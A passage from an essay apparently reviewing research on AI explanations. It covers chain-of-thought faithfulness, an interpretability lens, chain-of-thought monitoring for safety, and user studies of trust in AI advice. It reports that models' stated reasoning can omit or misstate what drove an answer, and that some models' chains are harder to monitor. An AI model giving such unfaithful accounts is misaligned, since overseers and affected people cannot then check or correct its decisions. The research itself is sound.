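Anthropic reports that the model uses these states in its reasoning. For instance, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the experimenters blocked the J-space, the model still held normal conversations but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. Most of what a language model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space.

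If this is right, a model can report some of its reasoning because that reasoning uses states the model can put into words. It would be unlikely to report accurately any steps that take place elsewhere. These may include the shortcuts for adding 36 and 59, although the addition study came before the lens and so could not have used it to check.

A concept in the J-space still isn't an explanation. The lens might show that "debts", "late payment" and "refuse" are all active while the lender's model reads an application, but not which led to which. A state can also be reportable without the model reporting it. The lens finds words that a state tends to produce in general, which may not be words the model writes this time.

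The evidence comes mainly from the company that built the model. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with Lindsey while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which helps check the tool but not the larger claims.

### The case against chain of thought as explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't enough to make a model interpretable. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret a model. By their own standard, the stated reasoning must be sound and disclose all the relevant causes, and the conclusion must causally depend on it. They don't require the reasoning to match the model's internals one-to-one.

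The requirement of soundness doesn't fit the descriptive definition. If the lender's model refuses an applicant because it has confused 26 with 16, and its chain of thought contains that mistake, the chain accurately describes bad reasoning. An applicant who wants to challenge the refusal needs that accurate description. A chain that replaced the mistake with correct arithmetic would be sound, but it would give a false account of how the model reached its decision.

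Their case for dependence and completeness is stronger. Besides the hint experiments, they point to errors that models correct without comment. In one example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step. Anyone following the written steps would get a different answer, so the 13 must have come from outside the text.

They think the design of language models makes this hard to avoid. To work out 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer, recognize 24 from the multiplication table for 8, and compute the division, all at the same time. A chain of thought has to present steps one after another, so it usually gives only one of these routes.

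Parallel routes also make it harder to test whether a model depends on a step it states. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that includes the step "144 = 12 × 12" on the way to the square root of 144. The model still answers 12 after experimenters delete the step, and they conclude that it wasn't relying on the step. But they also note that when one route is blocked, another can take over. The deletion shows that the model didn't need the step, but the model may still have used it when it was there.

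### When the model needs the text

The main reply is that chains of thought matter most on problems a model can't solve without them. A model can recall the square root of 144 at once, regardless of the reasoning it writes. But if it can't hold all the intermediate results of a long calculation internally, it has to read them back from its own text.

METR accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but asks whether it contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. According to PulseAugur's *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness*, a brief summary of METR's experiments, models' reasoning steps were almost always faithful when the problem was complex enough to require a chain. METR also built a detector that could often identify from the chain when a model had used a clue, even if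 the chain was unfaithful.

Other experiments fit this view. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. Young reports that the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors, to see whether a wrong step constrains what the model writes next, and links the causal role of the chain to task difficulty. Chen, Plaat and van Stein took internal features from two models solving maths problems with a chain of thought and inserted them into runs without one. This made the answer significantly more likely in the model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million.

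The reply is convincing about the steps a model needs, but it doesn't cover other influences on the answer. A model might need its written arithmetic to reach 16 and still refuse partly because of the manager's note. Monitoring also requires less of a chain than explanation does, because a developer can learn something useful from a suspicious phrase even if the rest of the chain is inaccurate. Developers can't assume that chains will stay as useful as they are now. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the chains of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

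### Which stated reasoning qualifies

The best candidate for an explanation is a chain of thought that the model needs to reach its answer and that contains the actual intermediate results. In the lender's case, an experimenter could change "50 − 24 = 26" to "50 − 24 = 36" and let the model continue. If it writes "36 − 10 = 26" and approves the loan, the answer depends on the written steps. The chain is then a reasoning trace that the applicant can read, and it explains the refusal at the level of those steps. If the model still refuses the loan, the written arithmetic may not affect the decision, or the model may have detected the error. The experimenter would need to try many applications and different errors to tell which.

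A model's stated reasons need a different test. *Position* describes one that changes the factors a chain of thought named as decisive and checks whether the model then behaves as the chain implies. Suppose the model writes that the late payment was decisive. If the lender removes the late payment and the model still refuses, the statement was false. If the model approves, the late payment did make the difference, though the test doesn't show how the model weighed it. The paper also suggests using such tests to train models to produce more faithful chains of thought.

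An account that the model gives after its answer has the weakest claim to being an explanation of its reasoning, and the addition case is a good reason not to accept one without separate evidence. Such an account can still be true, just as a clerk writing to an applicant from memory can get the steps right. A description by outside researchers can also qualify, because the definition doesn't require the model to be the author. The finding that the model reached "Austin" through "Texas" is a better explanation than most models could give of themselves, but it covers only that one sentence.

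Developers can also design the system so that its stated reasoning must be its real reasoning. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a computer program, and ordinary software then runs the program to get the answer. The lender could build a similar system to read bank statements and letters, fill in the three numbers and run the formula. The formula's steps would accurately describe how the numbers led to the refusal. They wouldn't explain how the language model concluded that there was one late payment on file, and it might have done so by mixing up two people with the same name.

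## Whether people understand and use the explanation

An accurate explanation may not help the person who receives it. Suppose the lender's program only recommends a decision, and a loan officer makes the final one. The officer sees "refuse" and a description of the steps from 30 points to 16. That description could affect the officer in at least four ways, and an experimenter needs a different test for each.

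| Outcome | Example | How an experimenter could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the process | The officer can work out what the program would recommend for another applicant | Ask for predictions and compare them with the program's output |
| Trusting the system | The officer believes the program is competent | Use a questionnaire |
| Accepting its advice | The officer refuses the loan, as recommended | Count how often decisions match the advice |
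| Accepting its advice only when it is right | The officer follows good recommendations and overrules bad ones | Count matches separately for right and wrong advice |

An officer can show one of these effects without the others. For example, an officer who follows the arithmetic may trust the program less after noticing that it ignores savings. One who accepts every recommendation will also accept the wrong ones. Researchers usually use the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The early experiments mostly measured trust and acceptance.

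### Auditors, insolvency professionals and shoppers

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The auditors could receive a trace, an account of the system's strategy, or a "justification". Here, a justification meant the support for a rule, so it was close to a deep explanation. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes the most.

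This result is hard to reconcile with the view that a good explanation describes the system's steps, since the support for a rule may not describe any step the system took. But the auditors' preference makes sense, because an auditor who learns that the system applied a rule still has to decide whether the rule is good.

Twenty people is a small sample, and Ye and Johnson expect their findings to hold only in fields like auditing, where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check. It is also hard to test in such fields whether explanations lead people to accept the right advice, because experimenters need to know which advice is right.

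Users don't always read the explanations a system offers. In a laboratory experiment with a knowledge-based system for financial analysis, researchers analysed what participants said as they worked. Participants asked for explanations when the output seemed odd and they had trouble making sense of it. Experienced professionals and novices differed in how much they used explanations and what they used them for. If loan officers behave the same way, they will question a surprising recommendation but may never open the explanation of a wrong recommendation that looks normal.

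In another experiment, 146 insolvency professionals used a fully working system. The 64 partners and managers were the experts, and the 82 less senior staff were the novices. While entering information, they could read general explanations of how the pieces of information were related. They could read further explanations after the system made its recommendation. Novices used the explanations available during data entry more than experts did, while experts made more use of those available after the recommendation. Novices also looked up more facts and definitions, and experts looked up more about procedures.

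The professionals were more likely to follow the system's recommendation when explanations were available. The more explanations experts read after receiving the recommendation, the more they followed it. But the experts chose what to read, so some may have read more because they already agreed with the recommendation. Adherence also doesn't measure whether the recommendations were worth following.

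In *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, Wang and Benbasat (2007) built a program that recommends products to online shoppers based on their stated needs, and tested it in a laboratory. They measured participants' beliefs that the program was competent, had the shopper's interests at heart (benevolence), and was honest (integrity).

| Explanation the shopper used | Beliefs that became stronger |
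|---|---|
| How the program reaches its recommendations | Competence and benevolence |
| Why it does what it does | Benevolence |
| Trade-offs between product features | Integrity |

Of these, "how" explanations are the closest to descriptions of a reasoning process. An account of how a program ranks cameras could be good evidence of the program's competence. It is evidence of benevolence only if it would have revealed any bias towards, for example, the cameras that earn the shop the most.

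Zhang and Curley (2018), in *Exploring explanation effects on consumers' trust in online recommender agents*, varied whether a program explained its reasoning process and whether the explanation used graphs or text. Each participant tried four versions. Both changes affected people's trust and their willingness to adopt the recommendations by changing how personalised the program seemed. A graph and a paragraph can describe the same process equally well, so if people trust one more, that does not necessarily mean it is more accurate.

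### The pattern across later experiments

*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard et al., 2026) reviews 107 experimental user studies published between 2000 and May 2025, found by searching 20 leading journals and conferences and then following up citations. The review doesn't combine the results into an average effect, so it can show which findings are common but not how large the effects are.

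Many of the studies found that explanations increased trust, and most of those that measured acceptance found that it increased too. Some found no effect on trust, and a few found that explanations reduced it, especially when the system's accuracy was low or medium. If a system is often wrong, an explanation that reduces people's trust in it may help them.

There is less evidence on decisions, and it is more mixed. Only a small share of the studies measured how well people performed the task. Some found that explanations improved performance, while others found no improvement or a decline. The proposed causes in those studies include too much information and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Few studies measured whether people noticed wrong advice.

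Understanding is hard to assess because researchers measure it in different ways. Some ask people whether they understand the system, and others test their knowledge or have them predict what the system will do. These measures can disagree, since an officer who has read a clear letter may sincerely report understanding the program and still mispredict its next decision. Herz and Klesel (2026), in *Theorizing Explanations*, reviewed 44 studies in information systems research and recommend that researchers use the "illusion of explanatory depth" more. This is people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do.

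People who actually understand a model may still miss its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with a model that predicted apartment prices. According to Reinhard and colleagues, participants who could predict the model's behaviour still had trouble spotting its errors when they had a lot of information to process.

Expertise also affects how people understand and use explanations, though not in a simple way. Reinhard and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin suggesting that people need knowledge of the subject to understand explanations, and one by Lee and Chew in which laypeople tended to rely too much on AI advice. An explanation that works for insolvency partners may therefore mislead their trainees, even if both groups understand the wording.

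### An experiment with used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people accept advice only when it is right. The 240 participants, recruited in Germany and Austria, had bought or evaluated used cars but weren't dealers or appraisers. Each participant looked at photographs and specifications of 16 cars and judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. All of them saw advice from the language model GPT-5.1, and half also saw a short explanation of it. Three car experts decided the correct answers, and the experimenters chose the cars so that the advice was right for 12 of the 16.

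| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Overruled the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Since the advice was right three quarters of the time, a group's accuracy is

accuracy = 0.75 × (share of right advice followed) + 0.25 × (share of wrong advice overruled)

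This gives 62.4 percent without explanations and 65.4 percent with them. The improvement was statistically significant on the one-sided test that Mishra and colleagues had registered in advance, but it would be borderline on a two-sided test.

With explanations, participants followed right advice 4.7 percentage points more often and wrong advice 2.3 points more often, and the difference between these increases could easily be due to chance. If explanations had helped people tell right advice from wrong, participants should not have followed wrong advice more often. The simplest interpretation is that explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI.

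Agreeing with advice more often improves accuracy if the advice is usually right. If the advice had been right only a quarter of the time and participants had behaved the same way, the same change in behaviour would have slightly lowered their accuracy, from 47.5 percent without explanations to 46.9 percent with them. These figures come from swapping 0.75 and 0.25 in the formula. In the experiment itself, someone who accepted all the advice without looking at the cars would have scored 75 percent, more than any group's average.

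Explanations may still affect people's ability to spot mistakes. Each participant received wrong advice about only four cars, so the figures for overruling wrong advice are less precise than those for following right advice. They are compatible with explanations causing a fairly large fall or a small rise in overruling. Participants who considered themselves familiar with used-car prices were more likely to overrule wrong advice, which suggests that knowledge of cars helped, although the explanations did not measurably do so.

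Half of the participants also saw two extra verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications. When these verdicts agreed, participants who saw them followed correct advice more often than those who didn't (80.0 percent compared with 70.8 percent) and overruled wrong advice less often (25.0 percent compared with 37.5 percent). But agreement was not evidence that the advice was correct, because the experimenters set its accuracy at 75 percent whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference.

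It is doubtful that the extra verdicts and the explanations described how the system reached its advice, although Mishra and colleagues write that they did. GPT-5.1 produced the photograph verdict, the specification verdict and the combined advice in three separate runs, so the first two weren't steps towards the third. The instructions for the combined explanation also prohibited any wording that would reveal a conflict between the photographs and the specifications. The experimenters filtered the explanations for length and forbidden words, but this doesn't establish whether the explanations matched the model's reasoning. The experiment is good evidence about how people respond to plausible reasons, but much weaker evidence about how they would respond to a true description of the process.

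### Checking the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Their standard is complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

Their main example is a program that decides whether there is a path through a maze. Without an explanation, a user has to trust the program or solve the maze themselves. If the program draws the path, the user can follow it and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. A faulty path doesn't prove that there is no other way through, so the user still has to solve the mazes where the program's path fails, but only those.

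Verification can make even a poor AI useful. In another of their examples, a person identifies 80 percent of images correctly and an AI identifies 10 percent, but its explanations let the person tell every time whether it is right. The person accepts the AI's answer when it is right and works alone on the remaining 90 percent of images:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Together they get 82 percent right.

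Most explanations in experiments don't allow this kind of check. Suppose an AI classifies a negative film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. Those words may have determined the result, but a reader who looks only at them will agree with the wrong classification, because the complaints that make the review negative are elsewhere in the text. Highlighting works much better when the question is where Einstein was born and the AI marks the sentence in a reliable source that names Ulm.

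Fok and Weld compared 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. They judged that explanations let people verify the AI's recommendations in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 did not show it. The remaining three did, but so did the same tasks when people saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores.

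Such a clean split is somewhat suspect because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and the line between the two groups isn't obvious. For example, they put a written rationale for questions about a long document in one group and an interactive rationale for a similar task in the other. The theory would be more convincing if independent judges rated the explanations before an experiment and their ratings predicted its outcome.

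The maze example also shows that a useful explanation can be very different from a description of the reasoning process. The program may have tried a thousand dead ends before it found the path, and the drawing leaves out all of them. A second program could even have drawn the path after the first one answered. The user wouldn't care, because the path proves the answer either way. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. They think faithful explanations may still help people learn what an AI can do over time and help developers find faults.

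Whether an explanation helps a loan officer check the AI's advice depends on what the officer wants to verify. No explanation, including the steps that led to 16, can show whether the applicant will repay, because that hasn't happened yet. Fok and Weld point out that two borrowers with identical applications may get identical advice, and one may repay while the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, an officer who followed the advice both times was right once and wrong once. Fok and Weld would rather judge officers by their strategy, which is appropriate if they rely on the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would.

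The applicant, however, may want to know whether the lender applied its own rules to the correct facts. The applicant can use the letter to check this. Faithfulness is essential here because the applicant is checking the process itself.

### Does the theory hold up?

The used-car experiment fits the theory well. A sentence about a car's condition or mileage doesn't establish what the car is worth, and the explanations made people agree with the AI more without measurably improving how well they caught its errors. Fok and Weld also predict that explanations people can't use to verify the AI's answer will improve results when the AI is better than the person, but only because people follow it more.

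Other results fit less well. Reinhard and colleagues report that Lee and Chew found counterfactual explanations suitable for identifying wrong advice, and that these explanations reduced overreliance among both experts and laypeople. A counterfactual can expose a bad reason, even though it usually doesn't prove what the right answer is. For example, a loan officer who learns that the program would have approved the loan if the applicant had lived on another street has reason to review the decision, even without knowing whether the applicant would repay.

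Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Mishra and colleagues, found a similar result with language models. Inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers in particular. Readers can notice that a text contradicts itself even when they cannot verify the answer by other means.

Fok and Weld acknowledge that an explanation can reveal an obvious error, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. They expect this to help only rarely, because an AI can give a believable reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one. Even when a bad reason alerts people to a wrong answer, they still have to work out the right one themselves.

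Verification is therefore the best-supported way for an explanation to improve a decision, but an explanation can also help by exposing a fault. This depends more on faithfulness than verification does. If the applicant's street appears in the explanation but the program never used it, an officer who overrules the recommendation because of the street may be rejecting good advice.

### What acceptance can establish

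If people accept a system's advice more often when it comes with a certain text, the text is persuasive, and people probably found it clear enough to act on. Neither finding is evidence that the text describes the system's reasoning.

Like the false message about eye contact at the border, an invented reason such as "this applicant has changed jobs too often" could persuade the lender's officers more than the arithmetic does, even though the program has no information about jobs. A study that measured acceptance would then rank the invented reason above the true explanation. An explanation may not even need a believable reason to increase trust. Mishra and colleagues cite experiments by Eiband and colleagues in which "placebic" explanations, which added no useful content, could still do so.

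In many studies, nobody could have checked the explanations against a working system. Reinhard and colleagues found that many experimenters used mock-ups, written scenarios, or a person secretly playing the AI, and that only a few used working systems. These substitutes are useful because they let experimenters control how often the advice is right. But if no system reasoned its way to the advice, the text had no reasoning process to describe, and the results show how people respond to texts that look like explanations.

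Measuring appropriate reliance doesn't solve the problem either. In the maze example, the drawn path helps people accept the right answers whether or not it is related to how the program found them.

A test of understanding is better at detecting a false explanation. If officers had to predict the program's recommendations for new applications, those who believed the message about jobs would wrongly predict some refusals, while those who had read the arithmetic would do well if they could follow it. But the test would miss a false description that always predicts the right result, like the stand-in with the allowance and the burden, so someone still has to check the code or the trace.
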